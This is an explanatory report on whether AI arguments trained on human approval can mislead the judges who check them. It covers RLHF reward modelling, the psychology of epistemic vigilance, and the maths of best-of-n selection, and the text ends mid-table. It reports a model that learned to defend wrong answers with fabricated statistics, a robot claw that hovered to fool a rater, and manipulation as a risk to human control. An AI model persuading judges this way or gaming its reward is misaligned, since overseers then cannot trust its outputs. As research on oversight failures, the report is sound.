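# Can AI arguments be optimised past the ability of human judges to check them?

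## Persuasion as a training target and what "unfathomable" could mean

An argument is a claim and the reasons offered for it, and persuasion means changing what someone else believes. Companies that build AI language models ask people to judge the models' answers, including arguments, and use those judgements to train and test the models. The judges sometimes mistake an unsound argument for a sound one, so training on their approval may produce unsound arguments that they approve of. The same judges would have difficulty noticing the problem.

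*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a model defended the same wrong answer before and after further training. The model was given a long text on open-access journals, which are free to read, and asked whether redirecting funds would improve the publications or bring publishers more money. The correct answer was that it would improve the publications. An early version of the model chose the other answer and gave a muddled defence, in which publishers stop charging readers and then spend the subscription money on research. After further training the model still chose the wrong answer, but now defended it with what looked like quotations from the text, including named researchers, dates and sums ($1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American). An evaluator with three minutes to decide wrote, "Agree! statement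 and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Wen and colleagues class the statistics as fabricated. Even genuine figures would not have settled the question, since a gain to a national economy is not income for publishers.

That evaluator was testing a finished model. The model's training had used a score derived from earlier human verdicts, and such training strengthens whatever raises the score. If a developer used the evaluator's "Agree!" in the next round of training, that round would strengthen this style of defence again.

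### How approval becomes a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. In a video game, the points can serve as the reward. Summaries and advice have no built-in score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's opinions instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked non-experts which of two short stretches of behaviour they preferred, and used the answers to train programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

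Developers can train a model with few human judgments because a second model scores answers in place of people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual method for language models. Developers first train a model to respond to questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model, which predicts those preferences. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score those answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring ones.

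The reward model commonly rests on a formula from the statistics of rankings, the Bradley–Terry model, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. The probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula doesn't represent why a rater chose an answer, so a preference for the correct answer and a preference for the answer with impressive statistics enter the calculation in the same way.

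Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective" and notes that RLHF is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, covers domains where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers. A persuasive explanation alone gets no reward in these domains. Relying on human approval is therefore most problematic for questions that have no automatic check, such as whether a policy is wise or a line of research is promising.

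### True, human and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "reward". Each is a number assigned to an output, given the question that prompted it. Their two experiments, on questions about long texts and on programming problems, show how much the three can differ.

| | Meaning | Questions about a text | Programming problems |
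|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | Whether the output is correct | Agreement with the answer that three to five readers reached without a time limit | Passing every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human reward | Whether a human judge approves the output | An evaluator's verdict within three minutes | An evaluator's verdict within ten minutes |
| Training reward | The automatic score that training optimises | A reward model's prediction of human judgements | Passing the two simplest tests |

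Developers care about the true reward, but measuring it at scale is rarely practical. They can measure the human reward, but not for all the many outputs generated in training, so they optimise the training reward.

People usually notice when only the training reward goes wrong. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising model from 2017 whose developers scored it with ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with reference summaries. It learned to write high-scoring summaries that were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them could reject them. The problem is worse when the output misleads the person who ought to reject it. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry, in which the model becomes better at convincing judges of wrong answers although nobody trained it to mislead. This is also harder to bring about, because training doesn't optimise human approval directly, so a trick that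 works on the reward model must also work on people. It is not very surprising that some tricks do, since the reward model was trained on people's verdicts and can pick up their weaknesses along with their knowledge. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs by hand have the same weaknesses and may conclude that the model has improved.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an older, non-verbal case from the 2017 work on human preferences. A simulated claw was supposed to grasp an object, and a person watching from a single camera angle judged whether it had succeeded. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they knew what the evaluator was failing to see. They may not know this when the output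 is a long argument about an unfamiliar subject.

### Three senses of "unfathomable"

Persuading a judge is not a fault in itself, since a good proof also persuades. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good health research and shame the client in the same session. If a judge records only that an argument was convincing, the verdict does not show which of the two convinced them.

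Here, an unfathomable argument is one that persuades a judge who cannot check it. "Cannot check" might mean three things, and each requires different evidence. This division is specific to this report.

(a) Judges could find the flaw, but not with the time or skill they have. The open-access case is an example. Its texts ran to about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 3,700 words, which take about a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluator had three minutes. Readers without a time limit had settled on the right answer, so people could find it. To show this kind of unfathomability, researchers can give the same arguments to judges with more time, more training or better tools and see whether they make fewer errors. Such limits are common. Wen and colleagues observe that much of the public feedback companies rely on comes from anonymous, untrained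 users who may spend a minute on a comparison.

(b) The judge does not understand the argument and defers to it. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave an example in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an "inscrutable argument about physics". The human can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse. If people always refuse, they permanently give up many things the AI could do for them. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expect such cases to become more common as AI systems grow more capable. People may then have to trust that developers trained a system to promote truth, or trust other AI systems to check it.

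Extra time will not help a judge who lacks ten years of physics training, but deference need not be a mistake. Patients accept diagnoses they could not have made, and the physics may be sound. An experimenter can test for deference by altering the argument and its stated source. If judges cannot restate the reasoning, keep their verdict when a crucial step is replaced by a false one, and change it when told that the argument came from a less reputable source, then the argument's content has little influence on their verdict.

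(c) The argument moves people for reasons that nobody can identify. This reading is the most alarming and requires the strongest evidence. El-Sayed and colleagues come close to it when they write that many manipulative techniques work below the level of awareness, so raters may overlook them or even rate them favourably. But their example is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and an analyst who reads the transcript can often recognise flattery that the flattered person missed. A rater's failure to see why an argument worked on her therefore doesn't show that nobody else could.

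To establish the stronger claim, researchers would need to find a persuasive effect that recurs with new listeners and remains after they match the arguments for evidence, length, tone, flattery and any other factor they can name. Analysts with ample time would also have to try to explain the remaining effect and fail. Even then the finding would be provisional, because someone might explain it later.

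The same argument can fall under different headings for different people. A layman may accept on trust an argument that a specialist could refute in an afternoon, so calling an argument uncheckable means little without specifying who the judge is and what help the judge has.

### Where the worry came from

Christiano's *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, distinguishes goals by whether success can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep those that work, or can build a model of Bob and search for the message that will persuade him. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice has no comparable method, because no quick measurement shows when the help has succeeded. Christiano's list of such contrasts begins with "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true", an example he credits to Wei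 Dai, a writer on AI risk.

He argued that machine learning widens the difference because it can search over vastly more strategies than a human campaigner could try. People will respond by improving their measurements and banning particular abuses, and this will work for a while. As the systems grow more complicated, finding fixes will also require trial and error against some measurable target, so the same problem will recur. In the long run, unaided human reasoning cannot compete with manipulation that improves by trial and error. The essay contains no data, and its argument depends on whether good judgement really is so much harder to measure than agreement.

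The comments on *What failure looks like* raised two disagreements. Wei Dai listed as a separate scenario that "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane", meaning that people fight over ideas with AI-made persuasion. Christiano agreed that this was separate from the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want, but Wei Dai replied that it looked to him like an extreme case of getting what one measures. The distinction affects what counts as evidence, because ordering propaganda from a machine is different from developing a model that picks up sophistry as a by-product. Carl Shulman doubted that a long slide into manipulation was stable. He thought people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to undo things like click-maximising manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano's median expectation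 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Burtell and Woodside brought the concern closer to actual products. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately don't require intent. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient, which Google had not wanted him to believe. They also describe how a system could become more persuasive by drafting many candidate replies and sending the one it predicts will persuade best. They add that companies have a commercial reason to prevent obvious falsehoods, which make a product look unreliable, but much less reason to prevent false statements that users are unlikely to catch. In their view, a population of sufficiently persuasive systems could contribute to people losing control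 of their own future.

Their case rests more on examples and plausible mechanisms than on measurement, and they list reasons why AI might persuade poorly. A chatbot has no body language and no first-hand experience of a restaurant it recommends. People often distrust new technology, although some may trust a machine more than a person. It was also unclear whether people, who tend to adopt the views of those around them, would do the same in a private conversation with a machine.

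A stronger opposing view is that people are hard to persuade in general, because they mentally check what others tell them to avoid being misinformed, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. There may also be a low limit on how persuasive arguments can be, so that even heavily optimised ones would be hardly more convincing than those people already encounter.

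## How people decide what to believe: the psychology of epistemic vigilance

People rely on others for much of what they know, but Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that believing everyone would be a bad policy. The main problem is dishonesty rather than ignorance, since other people are mistaken about as often as the listener is. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener and do best by choosing the information most likely to produce it, whether true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers could often gain by misleading them, and listening might do more harm than good.

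Yet people go on talking and listening. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust in what they hear well enough for speakers and listeners both to benefit on average, and that this ability probably evolved together with the ability to communicate. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without realising it, and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust.

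Vigilance may also make speakers more honest, since they gain less by lying when listeners check what they say. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned this claim, and Sperber (2013) defended it in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, attributing the reliability of testimony largely to listeners' vigilance. If Sperber is right, vigilance still gives speakers no reason to avoid falsehoods that listeners would never catch.

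### Checking the speaker and checking the message

Source vigilance means judging the speaker. A reliable speaker knows the subject and is willing to share that knowledge honestly. Knowledge and honesty can both vary with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is generally trustworthy on Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one. Judging reliability for each speaker and topic takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions instead.

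People judge very quickly from a face whether someone is trustworthy. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, which Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. The two sets of trustworthiness judgements correlated at 0.73, so extra time changed them little. This consistency doesn't show that the judgements are accurate. People are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training, and even when the speaker is a three-year-old. Knowing what a speaker stands to gain, or how often she has been right before, is more useful than watching her face. Children start to use such information early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate in the past, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

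Content vigilance means judging the message. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know, so Sperber and colleagues propose a method that takes less effort. Understanding a remark already brings some related beliefs to mind, and any conflict with those beliefs can serve as a warning. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes many years, so you must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. If Lucy were a drunken stranger, you would dismiss what she said. If you had only guessed at Gil's job, you would change your mind about it. If you trust Lucy and are also confident that Gil is a doctor, you have to think about which to doubt.

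Sperber and colleagues call this check imperfect, and one flaw matters especially for AI-written arguments. The check depends on the beliefs that come to mind, and someone who knows little about a subject has few beliefs that a false claim could contradict. The evaluator who accepted the fabricated figures about open-access journals probably did not know even roughly what the true figures were. Anyone would have doubted a claim that open access brought the British economy $40, but the evaluator had no obvious reason to doubt $1.7 billion.

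### What reasons are for

When listeners won't take a speaker's word for something, the speaker can offer reasons. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy tells Barbara that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does, but expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so. Instead, she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can then judge for himself whether the visits suggest a girlfriend, without relying on Barbara's opinion, although he may still be trusting her that the visits happened.

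Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, and Dan Sperber built a general theory on such exchanges, the argumentative theory of reasoning. They hold that reasoning mainly serves to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. The traditional view is that reasoning helps individuals correct their intuitions and make better decisions, but Mercier and Sperber object that it does this badly. People reasoning alone fail simple logic problems and show a strong confirmation bias, meaning they look for evidence to support what they already think. This bias makes it harder to find the truth, but it is to be expected if reasoning is for winning arguments. Psychologists have tried to explain the bias by lack of motivation or mental capacity, and Sperber and colleagues reply that attempts to remove those obstacles make little difference.

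The theory predicts that people are better at criticising other people's arguments than their own. When people disagree but want the right answer, each can look for reasons on one side and scrutinise the reasons on the other, which is less work than everyone searching for reasons on both sides. When everyone in a group already agrees, nobody criticises the shared view and the members tend to become more extreme. A judge who reads a single argument from an AI has an advantage over its producer because she has no stake in its conclusion, but she has to come up with the objections herself.

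The theory also gives some reason for concern. If people produce arguments in order to convince, then listeners' scrutiny is the main thing that keeps those arguments sound, and a speaker will use a bad argument as readily as a good one if it survives that scrutiny. Sperber and colleagues say that listeners evaluate arguments so as to be convinced "only when appropriate", but this describes the purpose of the ability, not how well it works on difficult material. They also describe several of their assumptions as "rather speculative".

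### Whether people believe first and doubt later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues argued instead that people automatically accept what they hear and may reject it afterwards if they have the time and motivation. In a representative experiment, they told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes the experimenters distracted them as they took in the signal. If people accept statements first, distracting them before they have processed the word "false" should leave them believing the statement. Participants did later tend to remember false statements as true when they had been distracted.

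Sperber and colleagues think the result depends on the statements used in the experiment. Nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. They cite a similar experiment from 2005, in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also think Gilbert's account is incomplete, because people who examine claims only when something makes them suspicious must already be paying some attention to whether claims are suspicious.

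In their own account, a listener interprets a remark as if she were going to accept it, then accepts it unless her checks find a reason to doubt it. The checks run alongside comprehension, and distraction can stop them. This is closer to Gilbert's view than the dispute suggests, since both predict that tired or indifferent listeners will accept falsehoods. A rater who has a minute for each of the two answers she is comparing, on a subject she doesn't care about, may be more like someone memorising Hopi words than someone who has just heard bad news about Patrick.

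Researchers still disagree about how gullible people are. Szegőfi (2025), in *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, divides misinformation researchers into "naivists", who regard people as gullible or mentally lazy, and "vigilantists", who think people guard themselves reasonably well. He tries to reconcile the two camps by showing how someone can deceive a vigilant person. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a philosophical paper, also takes a mixed position, arguing that people are remarkably gullible but can reject claims that are implausible or come from a dubious source.

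### The case against gullibility

Mercier is the best-known defender of the view that people are vigilant about what they believe. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) describes the idea he attacks, that people accept harmful messages because they are too deferential. *Not Born Yesterday* (Mercier, 2020) argues that history provides little support for this idea. Medieval priests despaired of getting peasants to follow Christian precepts. Flyers, automated phone calls and other campaign methods have a net effect close to zero on American presidential elections. Nazi propaganda barely persuaded its audience and failed even to make Germans like the Nazis. Mercier told Upworthy Science, in *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, that demagogues look powerful but are mostly good at sensing what a crowd already wants to hear.

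Mercier argues that most false beliefs do not come from gullibility. Some are intuitive. The ground looks flat, so a person with no other information will readily believe that the earth is flat. Other false beliefs are ones people profess but do not act on. Mercier suspects that someone who says the earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice would be shocked to run into the wall. People profess such beliefs for many reasons, including to impress or annoy others.

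Hugo Mercier expects people to demand more support for a claim the harder it is to reconcile with what they already think. A claim that fits needs little support, while a surprising one needs a trusted source or a good argument. Even small children are suspicious of an adult who claims to be 200 years old, and Mercier says they can tell very strong arguments from very weak ones by age two and a half. He thinks the more common mistake is to reject true but surprising messages, for example about vaccines or climate change. In *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says dozens and perhaps hundreds of experiments have found that people change their minds in the right direction when they receive a good argument, though often by less than one would like.

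If this is right, an AI that tried to argue people into strange conclusions would meet heavy resistance. The evidence against the power of mass persuasion is the strongest part of the case, because the persuaders had money, time and often state power. It applies less well to a judge who evaluates an AI's answer. A propagandist sends much the same message to millions of people who didn't ask for it and may already have strong opinions. The judge has usually asked a question, is reading an answer written for it, and may have no opinion yet. Experiments in which good arguments change minds also leave open whether bad arguments that look good would change them too, which is the concern here.

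Mercier himself expects vigilance to make mistakes in the modern world, where people receive information from unknown sources about matters that had no practical importance for their ancestors, such as the origin of species. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated the average person's gullibility, but finds the further claim that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful far less persuasive. Resistance to arguments also has a drawback, as in Christiano's example of the particle accelerator.

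### Obscurity and irrelevant equations

Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers of admired intellectuals often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". *Epistemic Vigilance* describes how this can happen. Suppose a thinker with a great reputation writes something that seems plainly false. A reader who checks it against her other beliefs would have to reject it and then question the thinker's authority. She can avoid this by supposing that the sentence has a deeper meaning and leaving the thinker or recognised interpreters to explain it. She then accepts a sentence she only half understands. Other readers take her admiration as further evidence of the thinker's greatness, although she has no better grounds for it than they do. Sperber thinks overappreciation can build on itself in this way across a whole population.

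The guru effect explains how admiration spreads when a guru has a reputation. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether unintelligible material could impress readers without a guru's reputation behind it. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers there held mathematics in too much awe. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them $0.50 for about five minutes' work. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research.

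Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food-sharing among the Meriam, an island people of the Torres Strait in Australia, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white Americans. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, the food-sharing one for half the participants and the employment one for the other half. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither study had anything to do with sequential effects, and the symbols in the equation corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

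On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The advantage depended on what they had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the added equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

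The differences between fields were larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.006). Experience of reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong in people who had read more than 100 reports as in those who had read between 10 and 100.

The effect is modest compared with the variation between individuals, whose rating differences had a standard deviation of 21 points. Eriksson did not test why the effect occurred, and he notes that people with scientific degrees might differ from the others in some respect besides mathematical training. The medical group was too small to be very informative. The equation gave participants no reason to think better of the research, but the extra points may partly reflect ordinary trust in journals, since someone who reads a summary of a published paper may reasonably assume that the paper explains its equations.

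Eriksson describes a similar result from a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues. Non-experts found explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them no more satisfying or less so. In both studies, people with the relevant knowledge weren't taken in by the irrelevant material. The studies therefore show judges who lack a particular kind of training giving credit for what they can't assess, rather than arguments that work for reasons nobody can identify.

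### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Obscure content can impress people, but so can prose that is easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people tend to treat it as a sign that a statement is true. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) cites work by Fazio and colleagues in which fluency affected people's judgements even when they knew enough to recognise a statement as false. It also cites a study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which the effect persisted despite explicit warnings.

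A paragraph can be grammatical, well organised and pleasant to read even when the reader can't understand its central step. In Eriksson's added sentence, for example, anyone could read the words "a mathematical model is developed" without being able to judge the equation beside them.

Repetition also makes a statement easier to process, and many studies have found that repeated statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Researchers have often regarded this as a basic bias that operates whoever is speaking. *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians* reports a preregistered test of that assumption with 2,484 participants, in which the researchers recorded their prediction and planned analysis in advance. They predicted that repetition would not make American partisans more likely to believe politicians they distrusted, and it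 did not. A cue that works when people have no particular view of the speaker may stop working once they distrust her. How much an AI gains from writing smoothly may therefore depend on whether its readers have reason to be suspicious of it.

### True statements that mislead

A speaker can give a false impression without lying or being obscure. An investigator funded by a drug company can truthfully say that some patients improved and leave out that most did not. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of how a listener might deal with this.

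Their model is Bayesian, which means that the listener assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and revises them by Bayes' rule. Write w for a possible state and u for what the speaker says. Then

P(w given u) = P(u given w) × P(w) / P(u).

P(w) is how likely the listener thought state w was before hearing u. P(u given w) is how likely the listener thinks the speaker would be to say u if w were the true state, so it depends on what the listener thinks the speaker is trying to do. A credulous listener assumes that the speaker wants to inform, while a vigilant listener allows that the speaker may want to persuade and may be choosing which true statements to make for that purpose.

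A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Ten patients took a drug. Either eight improved or only two did, and a listener considers these equally likely. The investigator describes one patient, who improved. If the listener is credulous, she assumes that the investigator chose the patient at random. She would then have had an 80% chance of hearing a favourable report if eight patients improved and a 20% chance if two did, so her confidence that eight improved rises from 50% to 80%. A favourable report about a second patient raises it to 97%.

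A vigilant listener thinks there is an even chance that the investigator mentions only patients who improved. Such an investigator could have given both reports whether or not the drug works, so the vigilant listener's confidence rises only to 60% after one report and about 61% after two. If only two patients improved, the credulous listener is now almost certain of a falsehood, even though everything she heard was true. If eight improved and the investigator was honest, the vigilant listener was slow to learn something useful.

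Fang and colleagues report this trade-off in their model. Credulous listeners learn quickly from cooperative speakers but are highly susceptible to persuasion. Vigilant listeners learn more slowly but form more accurate beliefs, and can do so even when the speaker is only trying to persuade. They do this by considering what else the speaker could have said. If an investigator who wants to promote the drug says only that some patients improved, a vigilant listener can infer that "most" would have been false, because she would have said "most" if she truthfully could.

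These results describe idealised listeners, and human judges may fall short of them. The inference requires the listener to suspect that the speaker has an agenda and to have some idea of what else the speaker could have said. A judge who hasn't read a long text doesn't know which other passages an AI could have quoted. A listener who learns slowly also needs more evidence before she can decide, which is a problem for a rater who has only a few minutes.

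In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams says that people can reason well and still reach false conclusions because they received selective evidence or trusted the wrong source. He also doubts that misleading material has surface features people could learn to spot. Emotional language is sometimes the honest way to describe a terrible event, and a calm phrase such as "enhanced interrogation" can hide one. If he is right, training judges to watch for a suspicious style will help less than giving them the missing facts.

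### Honest non-signals

Maynard's paper applies the theory to chatbots and suggests that some of their ordinary qualities may make people less vigilant, even without deception. A person who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually had to learn something about it. A person who patiently helps a stranger has given up time to do so, and one who has nothing to gain from the advice has less reason to mislead. A language model is fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, gives up almost nothing by being patient, and earns no commission. Maynard calls such qualities "honest non-signals". They are honest because the system really has them, and non-signals because they don't carry the information they would carry in a person.

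People have long experience of claims that take little effort to make, such as an advertiser's boast that a product is the best. Maynard argues that people discount these claims because they can see that anyone could make them and that the advertiser wants a sale. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to the user's own question and comes without an obvious motive. If vigilance consists of looking for reasons to doubt, and the usual reasons are absent, people may accept the answer by default.

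Maynard says nobody has yet tested this hypothesis directly, and he calls his framework "hypothesis-generating". He proposes experiments on, for instance, whether people find AI-written text less credible when it contains hedges and hesitations, and whether fluency adds more credibility to AI-written text than to equally fluent human writing.

Parts of Maynard's argument are open to doubt. The contrast with human speakers is less sharp than Maynard makes it, because people were never good at judging honesty from manner, as research on lie detection found, and many confident, articulate people know little about their subject. The claim about motives also needs qualifying, since Maynard grants that the organisations deploying an AI may have interests even if the AI has none. Although a model may lack a salesman's motives, training on human approval puts its answers under some of the same pressure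 as a sales pitch.

Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, because they use AI more, trust their own ability to notice mistakes, and are good at justifying what they have come to believe. He stresses that this is untested for AI. He does not distinguish between kinds of expertise, but Eriksson's results suggest that education may help mainly when it is in the subject of the argument. General research experience did not protect Eriksson's participants against the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were unimpressed by it.

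Maynard's own discussion contains the most important reason for optimism, which is that people learned much of their vigilance rather than inheriting it. They became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may come to treat fluent AI answers with similar caution. He expects the effects to be weaker when people have been warned that the system is unreliable, know the subject well, compare its answers with other sources, or repeatedly see it make mistakes.

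Sperber and colleagues noted in 2010 that people relied on Google's search rankings while knowing little about how Google produced them. They did not think this reliance was blind, because people had seen that the rankings were useful and could judge the pages they found. Reliance on an AI that writes computer programs or recommends restaurants is similar, since users find out fairly soon whether the program runs or the food is good.

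It is less true of an argument about policy or an unfamiliar branch of physics. People can learn from an AI's mistakes only if they discover them, and Maynard acknowledges that many go undetected. In the persuasion trials covered later, listeners often failed to notice false claims by AI. Users also learn to trust a system that is usually right. That trust is justified most of the time, but it may make them least careful on the rare occasions when care would help. People learned to distrust advertisements more easily because the advertiser always wants the same thing.

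The psychology suggests that an optimiser could raise a judge's opinion of an argument with technical material she can't assess, easy prose, true facts chosen to mislead, or appeals to a mistaken intuition. But in Eriksson's experiment a researcher chose the irrelevant equation and inserted it by hand, and nobody was selecting among thousands of arguments by their success. Judges also approve of clear explanations and correct answers, so training could increase their approval by producing more of those. We can't tell from the psychology of listeners which of these ways of raising approval training will find.

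## What optimising against a fallible judge selects for

When a developer keeps the arguments that a judge scores most highly, anything that raises the score becomes more common. Part of the score reflects whether the argument is sound. The rest is error, meaning everything else that moves the judge, such as an impressive equation or her mood that morning. In symbols,

score = soundness + error.

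An argument can score well because it is sound or because the judge errs in its favour, and the highest-scoring argument out of many usually benefits from both. Selecting arguments by score therefore also selects for judging errors in their favour, even if nobody intends it.

### Twenty tries at one judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones, and sees equal numbers of sound and unsound cases. If the model submits one argument per case, 90% of the arguments she accepts are sound.

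Suppose the model now writes 20 arguments for each case and submits one that the judge will accept, if there is one. An unsound case fails only if she would reject all 20, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, so about 88% of unsound cases get through. Almost all sound cases get through. For every 100 sound cases she accepts, she now accepts about 88 unsound ones, so an accepted argument is sound only about 53% of the time.

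| Tries per case | Unsound cases accepted | All cases accepted | Share of accepted cases that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 70% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it climb from 50% to 94% and might think the model had improved. The judge still judges a single argument as well as before, but her approval now means little because the model can find an argument she approves of in almost every case. A stricter judge delays this. If she accepted only 1% of unsound arguments, 20 tries would win her approval in 18% of unsound cases, and the model would need about 210 tries to reach 88%.

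### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that if a case is unsound, every argument the model writes for it is unsound. That is true if the model has to defend a false conclusion or cannot find the right answer. Suppose instead that each of the 20 arguments has a 50% chance of being sound, and the developer picks at random among those the judge accepts. Then 90% of the picks are sound, the same as with a single try. In this example, extra tries do harm only when the model cannot produce a sound argument.

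Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in computer programs. They had language models write many programs for each task, checked them with a benchmark's standard tests, and then ran more thorough tests. They counted a program that passed the first set but failed the second as a false positive. The false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remained, a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. The rise was steep for some models and gradual for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. When they treated a false positive as four times as bad as a correct program was good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared,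 even ignoring the computation used.

The example also assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the judge's errors depend on the subject, so that she believes anything about one subject in ten and makes no mistakes about the rest. Twenty tries then work no better than one, and she still accepts 10% of unsound cases. In a less extreme version, she accepts 20% of unsound arguments on half of all subjects and none on the other half. With twenty tries per case, she accepts about 49% of unsound cases, and 67% of the cases she accepts are sound. Dependence can also help the model. When a style of argument succeeds, training makes that style more likely in the next case, so the model may need only one try for that case.

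A judge who improves will let fewer unsound cases through, but she has to improve early to make much difference. If she halves her error rate on unsound arguments after the tenth try, 79% of unsound cases still get through. She could also trust an argument less when she knows it is the best of 20. With one try per case, her acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by nine, but with 20 tries it multiplies them by only 1.14. She would be right to be more doubtful, but she still would not know which arguments to reject.

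Finally, the 10% error rate has to apply to arguments that the model writes. If the judge has a weakness for a kind of argument that the model would not produce in a million attempts, a search of practical length won't find it. A low error rate on ordinary arguments also doesn't guarantee a low error rate on the arguments the model writes after training.

### How far quality falls

Selecting for error need not make arguments worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out a simple case in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected gain in quality is then

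gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)],

where Var, the variance, measures how widely something varies. If quality and error vary equally, an argument that scores four points above average is on average two points better than average and owes the other two points to error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the argument with the higher score is still the better bet.

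Other kinds of error do more damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, in which the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% spurious appeal.

| Output | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Spurious appeal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
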